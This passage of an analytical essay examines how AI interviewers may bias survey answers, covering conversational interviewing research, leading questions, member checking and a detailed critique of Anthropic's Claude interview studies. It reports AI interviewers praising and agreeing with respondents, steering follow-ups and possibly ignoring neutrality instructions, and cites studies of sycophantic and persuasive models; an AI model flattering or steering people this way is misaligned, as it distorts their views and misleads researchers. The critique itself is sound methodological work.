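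*Online vs Offline* (2024) compares first-party and third-party evaluations of social chatbots, but it doesn't test whether people rate a chatbot more kindly when the chatbot itself asks. Its third parties are outsiders who read the conversations, and their judgements didn't match users' own experience well. An experiment measuring a self-evaluation effect would need users as raters in both groups and should change only who asks for the rating. Replacing users with outside judges would remove any courtesy users feel, but also their knowledge of what the conversation was like.

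A fluent chatbot differs from the old tutor in ways that could make people more likely to be polite to it. It says "I", responds to what the person has just written and can apologise for a mistake. It may also come close to praising itself, as the tutor did, for example by announcing that it has fixed a fault and then asking whether that helped. It can also reply to a complaint, whereas people in the old experiments selected numbers and got no response. Someone who tells a chatbot that its advice was useless may expect an apology or a request for details, and can avoid both with a quick "yes, thanks".

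Users do show language models some courtesy. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), a study of real conversations, found that people were more likely to say "thank you" after the first turn and that the frequency rose until about the fourth. They typically said it in their last message. The study suggests that people begin as they would with a search engine and gradually move into something more like a human conversation. If so, a 90-second exchange might end before much courtesy develops, and a rating request at the end of a long chat would come when people are most inclined to be gracious. But thanking someone is an easy, polite way to end a conversation, so it doesn't show that the same person would give a higher rating.

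Daily use could weaken courtesy instead. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and repeatedly rated their relationship with it. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likeability fell with each interaction. Someone who has corrected the same assistant many times may not hesitate to do it again. Regular users also have a practical reason to be frank, because telling a chatbot that an answer is wrong is often the quickest way to get a better one.

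On the other hand, the students in the 1990s did not have to use the tutor again, whereas people who regularly use an assistant for work may prefer to keep things pleasant, or may suspect that it will remember a harsh rating. In the study by Vardoulakis, familiarity had opposite effects depending on whether patients used a virtual human or a text system.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may be fond of it and rate it highly no matter who asks. That fondness is part of their opinion and wouldn't by itself create a self-evaluation effect. The effect would appear if they gave the chatbot five stars when it asked, then told a researcher that it had become repetitive. Close attachment might make such a white lie more likely, as it can between friends, or it might make people more honest because they trust the chatbot with a complaint or want it to change.

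An asker that users accept as independent could also be hard to find. If people in 2022 could suspect that two laboratory computers were connected, people who rate a chatbot on its own company's page have much better reason to suspect a connection. A second chatbot with a different name might not help if it writes in the same style, because people in the early experiments treated one voice on two machines as a single speaker. If both askers then collected equal ratings, people could have felt no need to be polite, or they could have been polite to both.

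## What can an AI interviewer do that steers the answer?

The wording of an AI interviewer's questions can influence people who feel no need to be polite to it. A chatbot's question "What did you like about it?" prompts even a blunt respondent to start with something good. Survey researchers have argued for decades about how much freedom interviewers should have in what they say, and the argument matters again now that language models write their own questions.

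### The same words or the same meaning

*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) illustrates the dispute with a question about whether someone had more than one job last week. A respondent who babysits for several families asks whether that counts as one job or several. In strictly standardised interviewing, everyone has to hear the same words, so the interviewer mustn't answer and the respondent has to decide what the question means. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer can explain in their own words that the survey counts this as one job.

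Standardised interviews and interviews that allow explanation both aim for answers that researchers can compare. Supporters of standardisation worry that interviewers who explain things will each influence people in a different way. Their critics reply that the same words mean different things to different people.

In a 1997 laboratory experiment, Schober and Conrad had people answer questions about fictional characters, so that every question had a right answer. When a character babysat for one family, people answered very accurately in both standardized and conversational interviews. In complicated cases, such as babysitting for several families, answers were almost 60% more accurate in conversational interviews, but those interviews took more than three times as long.

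Real lives might contain fewer complicated cases, so the 2000 study interviewed 227 people across the United States twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was conversational for about half. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) summarises the results. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was standardised. When they said they had bought something in a category such as furniture, the purchase fitted the official definition 95% of the time in conversational interviews and 57% in standardised ones.

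West, Conrad and colleagues found little sign in a national face-to-face survey that interviewers differ more from one another when they explain things in their own words (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, 2018).

Answers to opinion questions are harder to judge because there is no official definition to check them against. Hubbard and colleagues re-asked 490 people five factual and five opinion questions and found that conversational interviewing helped about equally with both kinds, but they measured quality by how many answers changed. Someone who changes their forecast for the economy after hearing what "good times" means may have understood the question better, or the explanation may have swayed them. The risk of swaying people is small when the interviewer works from a prepared definition, and larger when a model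 makes up the explanation.

A language model can work either way. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* reports that in none of three studies of AI voice interviewers was the AI found to invent questions or ask them out of order. It also reports that these systems can clarify a question on request. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) hope that a model can combine the reach of a standardised web survey with the flexibility of a human interviewer.

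The word "conversational" causes some confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Wuttke and colleagues use it for in-depth interviews where the interviewer decides what to ask next. Conrad and Schober meant only that interviewers could explain the question, and they distinguished this from building rapport. Conrad and Schober's results support an AI interviewer that explains what counts as "using AI at work", but they are not evidence that one that praises, summarises and improvises will get more accurate answers.

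### Praise and agreement

Suppose a nurse says that an AI assistant saves her an hour a day, and the interviewer replies, "That's wonderful! What else has it helped you with?" Her answer may be true, but she now knows what kind of answer the interviewer likes, and that may influence how she answers the remaining questions.

In Ostrom and Goldstein's *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes*, human interviewers said "good" after answers on one side of an issue. People took the interviewer to lean towards that side, whatever they had learned beforehand about the interviewer's views, but the study doesn't show that they changed their answers to match. Verplanck's *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* comes closer, because it used reinforcement to get people to state more opinions in ordinary conversation, though that is different from changing which opinions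 they state.

Praise was common in a 2026 trial of an AI interviewer. In *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)* (Downes, Krys and colleagues, 2026), a chat agent built on GPT-4 Turbo interviewed nine people in a 12-week weight management programme in Bristol. The agent messaged them on WhatsApp twice a week to ask how the sessions had gone and whether they were applying what they had learned. It was prompted to ask one question at a time and not to lead participants.

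In a study by Downes and colleagues, an AI interviewer often endorsed what participants told it. When one participant reported ordering a black coffee instead of cake and hot chocolate, the AI replied, "That's great to hear." Such endorsements of people's opinions, feelings or behaviour were more common than general encouragement, such as thanking them for sharing. The researchers found no case in which the AI challenged an answer or explored an apparent contradiction. One participant said the positive feedback made them happy, and another found it validating when the AI reflected their thoughts back.

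The agent may not have literally broken its instructions, because "That's great to hear" comes after an answer and isn't a leading question. A researcher who wants a neutral interviewer probably has to forbid praise separately, and even then the model may not comply.

Participants mostly spoke well of the programme and of their own progress. The agent's praise may have encouraged this, but people who complete a 12-week programme probably like it, and the study had no comparison group with a neutral agent. The agent may also have made some people more honest. One participant said they would soften a criticism if the facilitator asked, to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. Participants answered at least part of 80% of the scheduled sessions, and the friendly tone seems to have kept them involved, so a colder agent might have collected less biased answers but from fewer people.

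Agreement is a stronger cue than praise. If a teacher says that chatbots are ruining students' writing, an interviewer might reply, "You're right, a lot of teachers are seeing that." This endorses the opinion and suggests that it is widely held. A teacher who was about to mention two students whose writing improved may now leave them out.

Language models tend to agree with their users, which makes this kind of steering likely. It may also be hard to see in the results. An interviewer that always favours AI would raise the average rating, but one that agrees with everybody might leave the average unchanged and make the public look more divided than it is, as a mix of eager and defiant respondents could.

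### Leading questions

If a respondent says an assistant is "fine, I suppose", and the interviewer asks "How much time does it save you?", the interviewer has assumed that the assistant saves time. The respondent can reject the assumption, but naming a number is easier.

Evidence from human interviewers is less clear than the textbook advice. *Suggestive interviewer behaviour in surveys* notes that experiments on suggestive questions have had rather divergent results. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* examines a related risk in tests of draft survey questions, where respondents who are asked whether a question was confusing may say yes even though it gave them no trouble. An AI interviewer that asks "Did you worry about your privacy?" could likewise lead people to report a concern they did not have.

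Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, checked how well an AI interviewer followed its instructions when interviewing Americans about immigration and tariffs. The prompt allowed at most three follow-up questions, asked one at a time and none of them leading. The researchers used a language model to check the transcripts, and it flagged about half of the interviews for breaking a rule.

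Most of the violations were fairly harmless. More than 95% of the interviews that broke a rule contained a double question, such as "Do you trust it, and does your employer encourage it?" A little over 60% of respondents answered both parts. The checker flagged the interviewer for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%. Many of the apparent pushbacks were only requests for an example.

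This is reassuring about hostile interviewers, but the search for bias concentrated on corrections and pushback, both forms of disagreement. The agent in Bristol agreed too much, and a similar check could have missed that.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which AI interviewers question simulated participants. A language model reads the transcripts in ten-turn excerpts and counts leading questions, defined as remarks that suggest a desired answer, contain an assumption or steer the participant. It separately counts remarks meant to encourage the participant or build rapport, and it scores from 1 to 4 how well the interviewer adapts its questions to the answers.

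Three people with experience in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts to check these measures. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 depending on the measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with their median rating ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so it did about as well as the experts, who did not always agree on what counts as leading. Ivey and colleagues also had five AI interviewers question 450 real people, and the simulations predicted fairly well how each interviewer behaved.

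Ivey and colleagues point out that some schools of interviewing use leading questions on purpose, so a high count of them isn't necessarily a flaw. A "doxastic" interview tries to record what people already think or have experienced, so the interviewer tries not to influence the answers. An "epistemic" interview asks people to defend their opinions, and a provocative question can help. For example, the interviewer might ask someone who wants to ban AI in schools to explain whether the ban should cover a blind student's reading software.

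The epistemic method may suit a developer who wants to know what people think after some reflection. But the interviewer would have to press supporters and opponents of AI equally hard, and the developer would have to report the results as opinions formed under questioning. If the developer presents them as what the public thinks, the leading questions become a source of bias again. The scores describe only what the interviewer did, not whether any answers changed.

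### Summaries and the choice of what to follow up

An interviewer can also change how an answer is recorded by summarizing it inaccurately. Suppose a clerk says, "I use it for letters, but I read each one twice before I send it." The interviewer replies, "So you find it useful, but you don't really trust it. Is that right?" The clerk says yes. The summary may be correct, or the clerk may read every letter twice, including those written by colleagues, and the interviewer may have introduced the idea of distrust.

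An AI interviewer can summarise the conversation at the end and ask whether the person agrees with the summary. Qualitative researchers call this member checking, and they use it to catch their own misunderstandings. Cuevas, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, tried it with a chatbot that asked employees of a technology company which values AI systems should respect. The chatbot summarised the conversation for 122 of them, and all but seven agreed with the summary. Cuevas and colleagues see member checking as a promising way to validate results.

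The agreement is less convincing because people don't always reject bad summaries. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, 1,800 people took a survey in a chat window, and the chatbot asked some of them to confirm the categories it had assigned to their answers. People sometimes confirmed a wrong category, which Barari and colleagues attribute to acquiescence, and this slightly raised the error rate. Those categories were short and simple, and a paragraph that is mostly right but slightly too enthusiastic may be harder to reject.

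Researchers can catch such errors if they keep the original words. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) did not routinely collect them. Their participants, software professionals and students in Brazil, talked to a customised version of ChatGPT for 10 to 15 minutes, then asked it for a structured summary and submitted that. The team analysed 66 submissions and says it didn't test how faithful the summaries were. In two cases the submission covered a different topic from the one recorded in the participant's questionnaire, but a slant in the wording would be much harder to notice.

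An AI interviewer can steer an interview by choosing what to follow up, even if every question is neutral. A pharmacist might say that an AI assistant is quick but once got a child's dose wrong, and the interviewer might reply, "Could you tell me more about how quick it is?" The transcript will then contain several sentences about speed and half a sentence about the dose. Anyone who counts themes, or has a model count them, will conclude that speed matters most to this pharmacist.

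One participant in the study by Cuevas and colleagues trusted the chatbot because they thought it would be more objective than a human interviewer, who would highlight whatever the interviewer cared about. That is possible, but a model also has to choose what to ask about next, and its choices may follow a pattern.

Ivey and colleagues' results show that an AI interviewer's choice of questions depends heavily on the instructions and software around the model. All five of their interviewers used GPT-5.4 mini, but they behaved differently. One worked through every subtopic in the interview guide and asked for missing details. Another tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer, and one person complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time. Someone else might have invented an answer to end the repetition. People who felt uncomfortable often reported the question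 or left a note afterwards instead of telling the interviewer, so it had less reason to change its approach.

Common measures of interview quality can miss this steering. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, asked about 600 gamers for their views on two game trailers, half through a chatbot and half through an ordinary online survey. The answers given to the chatbot were more informative, specific and clear. But the paper also cites earlier evidence that people are too positive when they give opinions to an artificial agent. Respondents' own ratings don't rule out steering either, because those who called Wuttke and colleagues' AI interviewer impartial couldn't easily have noticed if it had skipped a follow-up question.

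### Distorted reports and changed preferences

The effects described so far distort what respondents say or what gets recorded, but leave their views unchanged. An interview can also change the views themselves. Suppose a teacher wants to ban chatbots from homework but tells a friendly AI interviewer that a few uses might be acceptable. If she then votes for a complete ban at the next staff meeting, the interview distorted her answer. If the interviewer's questions convinced her and she votes for a partial ban, the interview changed her preference.

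Austin and colleagues tested whether interviews change people's answers by randomly assigning 2,243 people to five groups. In three of the groups, people began by choosing an answer on a seven-point scale. The first group then explained their answer to the AI interviewer. The second got only a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third, a control group, explained nothing. All three groups answered the same scale questions again after questions about personality and politics. The table compares the first two groups with the control group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

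| Difference from the control group | After the fixed "why" question | After the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on immigration | 6 points more (2 to 11) | 13 points more (9 to 18) |
| Changed their answer on tariffs | 3 points more (−1 to 7) | 8 points more (4 to 11) |
| Moved away from the middle on immigration, in scale steps | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
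| Moved away from the middle on tariffs, in scale steps | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

People who had explained themselves to the AI gave very slightly more polarised answers the second time. On immigration, it was as if 6 people in every 100 had moved one step further from the middle. For tariffs, the lower limit of 0.02 looks like a misprint for about 0.002, since the interval should be roughly symmetrical. If so, the interval only just excludes zero.

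The fixed question had almost the same effect on views about immigration, although the interval for that effect includes zero. Giving reasons may therefore be what polarises people, whoever or whatever asks for them. But the AI interview more than doubled the number of words people wrote, and it unsettled more answers than the fixed question did, perhaps because it drew out more reasons.

Another group talked to the AI before choosing an answer. Their support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 steps higher than in the other groups, but their views on tariffs didn't differ. The interview could have caused the higher support, but so could the wording of the question. Only this group's scale question began by asking for a summary of their thoughts "now that you have discussed this and thought it through".

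The AI in this experiment had instructions to be neutral, but one that favours a side can have larger effects. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

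Later experiments used conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting them to persuade increased it by up to 27%. More than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later. That is hard to explain as courtesy towards a chatbot, so at least some people had probably changed their minds. An interviewer that isn't trying to persuade anyone should have a much smaller effect.

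An AI can also change people's views simply by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. Those who dealt with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, and they rated its replies more highly. The model was giving advice about personal conflicts, but an interviewer that agrees with a complaint about AI might strengthen it in the same way.

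Questions can change people's behaviour too. In the Bristol trial, participants said the chats reminded them of what they had learned and helped them stick to their plans. The researchers wanted to observe how people were getting on with the programme, but the interviews may have become part of the programme. An employee who answers weekly questions about how AI has helped at work might start looking for new ways to use it, and then truthfully report that it helps more.

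A changed preference is harder to detect than a distorted report because asking again doesn't reveal it. If the teacher was only being agreeable, she may give her original answer on an anonymous form the next day, and the difference would expose the distortion. If the interview persuaded her, she will give the same answer on the form as she gave the AI, and a researcher could easily take that agreement as proof that the interviewer had no influence.

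To see how an interview changed people's views, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. They can ask people beforehand, but giving an early answer may commit them to a position. Austin and colleagues allowed for this by having the control group answer twice as well. Most records of AI interviews include neither an earlier answer nor a control group, and respondents may not remember having thought differently before.

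The person may not even have had a preference before the interview. Hubbard and colleagues mention a long debate over whether people hold stable attitudes or construct them when asked. Austin and colleagues see no clear way to decide whether the quick answer or the one after an interview is the "true" attitude. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should remember their medical history may form a view only during the interview. They might sincerely reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the interviewer asks first about convenience or about data leaks.

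## What do AI developers' own interview studies show?

In Anthropic's largest interview study, an AI interviewer asked Claude users about their hopes for AI before asking about their worries. That study and a smaller one before it are probably the best-documented cases of a developer using its own model to ask people about AI. Neither had a comparison group that was interviewed by a human or given a plain form, so neither can measure an interviewer effect. But Anthropic has described much of its method, and several participants have posted their transcripts, so readers can see where the interviewer could have influenced the answers.

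### Interviews with 1,250 professionals

Anthropic published the smaller study in December 2025. It covered 1,000 people from many occupations, plus 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The company recruited them through crowdworking platforms, but all had a main job other than crowdwork. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes in a text chat with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with special instructions. It introduced itself as Claude from Anthropic's research team, so participants knew the interviewer was Anthropic's own product.

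Staff first wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It explained how to plan an interview and included the company's hypotheses about each group. The model used it to draft questions for a stated research goal, and human researchers edited them. Another system prompt covered good practice during the interviews. Afterwards, a researcher and the AI interviewer analysed the transcripts together, and a separate AI tool grouped the themes and counted how many people raised each one.

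Psychologists often keep the hypothesis from the people who deal with participants, because an experimenter's manner can give it away. Anthropic put its hypotheses into the planning prompt and doesn't say whether the model still had access to them during the interviews. The only hypothesis it spells out is the mild one that creatives and scientists would differ in how they took up AI and what worried them about it.

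The interviewer certainly had the research goals, and these could steer a conversation too. For the general sample, the goal was to understand how people "integrate AI tools into their professional workflows", which assumes they do. Someone who uses AI only to check spelling in emails would still get ten minutes of questions about it, and might make it sound more important than it is. The goal for scientists mentioned trust and barriers to adoption, and trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of their interviews. Scientists may well have good reason to distrust AI, but the research goal also gave the interviewer a reason to raise the subject.

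Anthropic lists demand characteristics as one of the study's limits. Participants knew that an AI was asking about their use of AI, which could have changed their answers or their willingness to engage. Anthropic also warns that crowdworkers may be unusually positive about AI or experienced with it, that a text interviewer misses tone of voice, and that people may describe their habits inaccurately because they misremember them or want to give socially desirable answers.

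The socially approved answer in the interview may have differed from the approved answer at work. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker said that they had a colleague who hated AI and that they told nobody how they worked. They told an AI interviewer something they hid from colleagues, which is consistent with the research on embarrassing admissions. But an AI company's own interviewer is also an especially safe audience for admitting to AI use. Someone who refuses to use AI might have found the same interview less comfortable.

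### A satisfaction rate of 97.6%

Participants also rated their satisfaction with the conversation from 1 to 7. Anthropic reports that 97.6% chose 5 or more and about half chose 7. It also reports that 97% felt the interview had captured their thoughts well and 99% said they would recommend the format. If all 1,250 participants answered, 30 chose 4 or less and 11 wouldn't recommend the format.

The company says it surveyed people "after the interviews", but not whether Claude asked the questions or people filled in a separate form. This matters more here than elsewhere in the study because the questions were about Claude's performance. If Claude asked them, people could have rated it more highly out of courtesy. That is less likely with a form, though crowdworkers might still have wanted to please the company that was paying them.

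Even so, courtesy could hardly explain the whole result. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, removing a courtesy effect of 0.2 standard deviations would lower the 97.6% figure to about 96%. Removing a full standard deviation, close to the smallest effect that Nass and his colleagues reported, would still leave about 84%, so most participants probably didn't mind the interview.

It is less clear that they preferred it to anything else. Wuttke and colleagues' German respondents also rated an AI interviewer well, yet many wanted an ordinary survey next time. A yes-or-no question about recommending a format doesn't mention an alternative, and some people may say yes out of habit.

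### Why 65% and 47% can both be right

Anthropic checked one interview result against its analysis of how people used Claude. In augmentation, AI works on a task with the user, while in automation, AI does the task itself. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation. In the analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified. Excluding the unclassified tasks raises the augmentation share to 49% and narrows the gap between the two sources from 18 points to 16.

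It's tempting to read this gap as the amount by which people flattered themselves in front of the interviewer. Anthropic offers five possible explanations, and three of them don't require anyone to have given a wrong answer:

- The crowdworkers and the Claude users were different people.
- Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so a conversation can look more automated than the work really was.
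- Participants may use other companies' models for some tasks.
- What people report about their style of working may differ from what they do.
- Professionals may see their use of AI as more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

The gap may also arise because the 65% counts people and the 47% counts tasks. If 65% of people use AI for augmentation in 60% of their tasks, the other 35% do so in 23% of theirs, and everyone has the same number of tasks, then augmentation makes up 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.23, or about 47% of all tasks. The two figures would differ even though everyone had described their main use correctly. Heavy users who automate a lot would widen the gap, since they contribute more tasks but each count as one person.

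Only the last two explanations on Anthropic's list could involve the interviewer, and even these could apply without one. A person who fears looking lazy might stress collaboration on any questionnaire. Someone who wanted to please an AI company would have no obvious reason to prefer one answer to the other. The comparison is a good reason to be careful with self-reports, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Claude's presence changed them.

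### How 80,508 users talked about their hopes and fears

The larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people to an interview in the Claude app if they had a free or paid personal account that was at least two weeks old. Claude asked a fixed list of questions and added follow-up questions of its own. Other programs built on Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

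Three participants have posted what look like full transcripts, in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. All three interviews followed the same order. The interviewer asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, then what they would want if they could "wave a magic wand". It then asked what larger hope lay behind the wish and when AI had felt like a step towards it. It asked how AI might develop in ways that went against this vision only after those questions.

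This order affects the finding that, for 81% of people, AI had already taken a step towards their vision. Anthropic gives the question as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", which people can answer with a no. In the three transcripts, though, the interviewer asked people to describe a time when this had happened, which assumes there was one. Three interviews can't show what everyone was asked, but the wording is so similar across them that it probably came from the script.

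The 81% appears to be the sum of six categories of success, from productivity to emotional support. The remaining 19% fell under "AI hasn't delivered". If most people got the leading version of the question, the 19% had to reject its premise, so their disappointment is probably real. Others may have offered the nearest success they could think of. The participant in *what the ai* wished for help with 3D modelling. When asked for a step towards that, they described a software project that AI had helped them finish. That answer could easily be counted as a yes, although it doesn't show that AI had helped with 3D modelling.

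The interviewer could also prevent mistakes. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual effects artist described starting a forgotten job on their workstation from a plane, but didn't mention AI. The interviewer asked whether AI had played any part or whether the remote-access setup deserved the credit. The artist then explained that Claude Code had found the right file and started the job, which a fixed questionnaire would have missed.

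The other headline figure, that 67% of people view AI positively, comes from ratings of the transcripts rather than from anyone's direct answer. Anthropic had each transcript rated from 1 to 7 for overall sentiment towards AI and counted ratings of 5 or more as positive. Much of every interview was about wishes and successes because the interviewer had asked about them. If the interviewer had begun with fears and failures, the same person might have produced a gloomier transcript without holding a different opinion. A chart in the report labels the other third negative, although that group should include everyone rated 4, the midpoint of the scale.

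Follow-up questions may have shaped a subtler finding. Anthropic reports that many people started with productivity but raised other priorities when the interviewer asked what their vision would make possible. A wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* treats the second answer as the deeper one. That may be right, and asking why people want something is a reasonable way to understand their wishes. But asking for a "larger hope" makes "I'd like to answer emails faster" sound inadequate, so people may have looked for a nobler answer.

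The interviewer also sometimes supplied the words. The visual effects artist wanted reminders, an up-to-date calendar and automatic grocery orders. The interviewer suggested that the deeper goal was to free up "mental bandwidth", and the artist agreed. The artist later talked about ADHD, so the interviewer's suggestion may have been accurate. But one of the report's categories, life management, includes reducing people's mental burden, and anyone counting how often people talk about mental load would have to separate the interviewees' words from Claude's.

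The interviewer also praised answers often. When the blogger behind *anthropic research subject #80,508* compared working with AI to conducting an orchestra, the interviewer called this a "powerful image", and it later called another answer "beautifully articulated". It was just as agreeable towards criticism. When the artist asked what work Anthropic's staff considered redundant and why the staff's own work was different, the interviewer replied that people who build such systems often don't consider who is harmed. The artist clearly felt free to criticise the company to its own AI.

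### Which findings could survive

Anthropic acknowledges that asking for positive visions first, and then for concerns that conflict with them, may have led people to focus on the positive and on tensions between the two. It argues that the interview's structure can't fully explain the results. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, but the link between hopes and fears was much weaker for economic topics. If the script had created these links, one would expect them to be about equally strong.

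This is a fair argument against a simple effect of question order, but it is weaker against an interviewer that improvises. Claude asked the visual effects artist whether their hopes could coexist with the harms they had described or whether one undermined the other. If Claude asked people who talked about loneliness such questions more often than people who talked about money, that would also make the links uneven.

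| Finding | How Anthropic obtained it | What would remain if the interviewer made people more positive |
|---|---|---|
| 81% have seen AI take a step towards their vision | Examples that people gave when the interviewer asked for one | Many real successes, but not the percentage |
| 67% view AI positively | Ratings of whole transcripts | Neither the percentage nor, with certainty, the majority |
| Many people have both hopes and fears | Separate questions about each | The coexistence, but not how tightly the two are linked |
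| People in Sub-Saharan Africa are more likely than North Americans to have no concerns, 18% against 8% | A comparison between regions | The difference, if the interviewer affected both regions equally |
| Some people have lost work to AI or learned a trade with it | Detailed accounts of their own experience | The accounts, but not how common such experiences are |

In a study with 70 languages, it is a strong assumption that interviewer effects were the same in every region. Claude may praise people more warmly in some languages than in others, and complaining to an interviewer may be ruder in some places. Anthropic suggests other reasons for the difference between regions, including that AI has reached fewer workplaces in poorer countries and so threatens fewer jobs there. Interviewer effects could contribute alongside these.

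Using Claude to code the answers adds another difficulty. According to *Compacting*, a blog post about the study, the study's appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", so people checked at least some of the results. Such a check can show that Claude reads a transcript much as a person would, but not whether the participant would have said the same things to a different interviewer.

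Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) relies on coding even more heavily, because the interviewer never asked directly about much of what the study reports. Claude inferred people's occupations, the threat to their jobs and how much more productive AI had made them. The average productivity score was 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 1 means less productive, 2 means no change and 3 to 7 all mean gains. About 42% of people gave no clear indication either way.

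In a hostile blog post, *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, flyingpenguin objects that Anthropic's own product recruited, interviewed and scored people who had chosen to use it. According to the post, a footnote says that an earlier version of the scale had produced almost only 6s and 7s, and flyingpenguin sees the new scale as a way to hide this. Stretching a scale when scores bunch at the top is ordinary practice, and the post offers no good evidence of bad faith. The first objection is stronger, because the same blind spot could affect both the interviews and the coding.

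The economic report's comparisons are somewhat more reliable than its averages. The share of people who saw a threat to their own job was 1.3 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in the share of their occupation's tasks that people bring to Claude. General cheerfulness wouldn't produce that pattern. But an interview coder biased toward seeing programmers as anxious might strengthen it by classifying ambiguous remarks as fear. Anthropic says the findings should be confirmed with surveys that ask direct questions.

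Kelley Cotter and her Penn State colleagues object to the method on broader grounds in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026). They argue that good interviewers consider how their own background affects what people tell them, and report this to readers. An AI interviewer has no life history to consider, but it isn't neutral, because its training data and its makers' choices also reflect a point of view. They note that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in the larger study. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell whether the interviewer was instructed to praise people or did so by default. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered these critics publicly, although its reports had already conceded some of their points.

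### Who agrees to be interviewed by an AI

Who took part in these studies may matter more than anything the interviewer said. The invitation appeared inside Claude, so people who avoid AI altogether could not have received it. Users who find chatbots tiresome had little reason to accept another conversation with one. Of the three people who posted their transcripts, one, a blogger, accepted because they build technology and wanted to see what the interview was like. The other two also use AI for technical work.

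Suppose half of Claude's users are positive about AI, and they are twice as likely as the rest to accept an interview. Then 67% of the people interviewed will be positive, the same as the report's headline figure, even if the interviewer influences nobody. The report gives no response rate that would show how closely this example matches what happened. A larger sample would correct neither this kind of selection nor the influence of a single interviewer.

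According to *Compacting*, the study's appendix says that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam makes sense, but a curt answer can also be sincere if the person is unimpressed by AI. The share of participants who were positive about AI would fall from 67% to 48% if none of the discarded participants were positive, and rise to 76% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on the discarded interviews, which outsiders can't see.

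*Compacting* also quotes Anthropic as surprised by how candid people were about grief, mental health crises and money troubles, which its human researchers rarely hear about. The company thinks people risk little socially by being vulnerable when the listener isn't a person. That fits the experiments on disclosure, but selection could produce the same impression, because people who already confide in Claude may have been more willing to take part. Even if only 1 in 100 participants had told a painful story, the researchers would have had about 800 to read.

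Under Anthropic's privacy terms for the December sessions, the interviewer might draw on a user's earlier conversations if they had switched on Claude's memory. This could change the questions, since an interviewer with a record of a person's successful project can steer towards it.

Another Anthropic survey reached people who don't use AI. At about the same time, the polling company YouGov put written questions to 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, which published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). Of the respondents, 64% were worried about AI taking jobs, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops. In the Claude interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised concerns about jobs and the economy.

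The gap between 64% and 25% is weak evidence that people hold back in front of Claude, because the survey and the interviews differed in format and sample. The survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked how much each one worried them, while the interviewer waited for them to name their own. People tick far more worries on a list than they think of unprompted. The samples also differed in how much people used AI. In the survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it, so heavy use explains only part of the gap. The difference in format probably explains much of the rest, but nobody knows how much is due to the interviewer.

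### From interview to model

Anthropic hasn't reported training a model directly on either set of interviews. Participants in the first study agreed to research and to the public release of their transcripts. Anthropic wrote that such conversations could help improve Claude's character and training. Since the transcripts are public, other developers could use them too.

Anthropic's terms for the second study allow it to use the answers to "improve our models and services", which is broad enough to permit training but doesn't show that any took place. The March report says that the interviews inform how the company builds Claude, and that they reinforced work already under way and suggested new questions. By that account, the answers influenced the model through the decisions of people who read the results. A biased percentage could still matter, for instance if it led a team to think a problem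 was rare.

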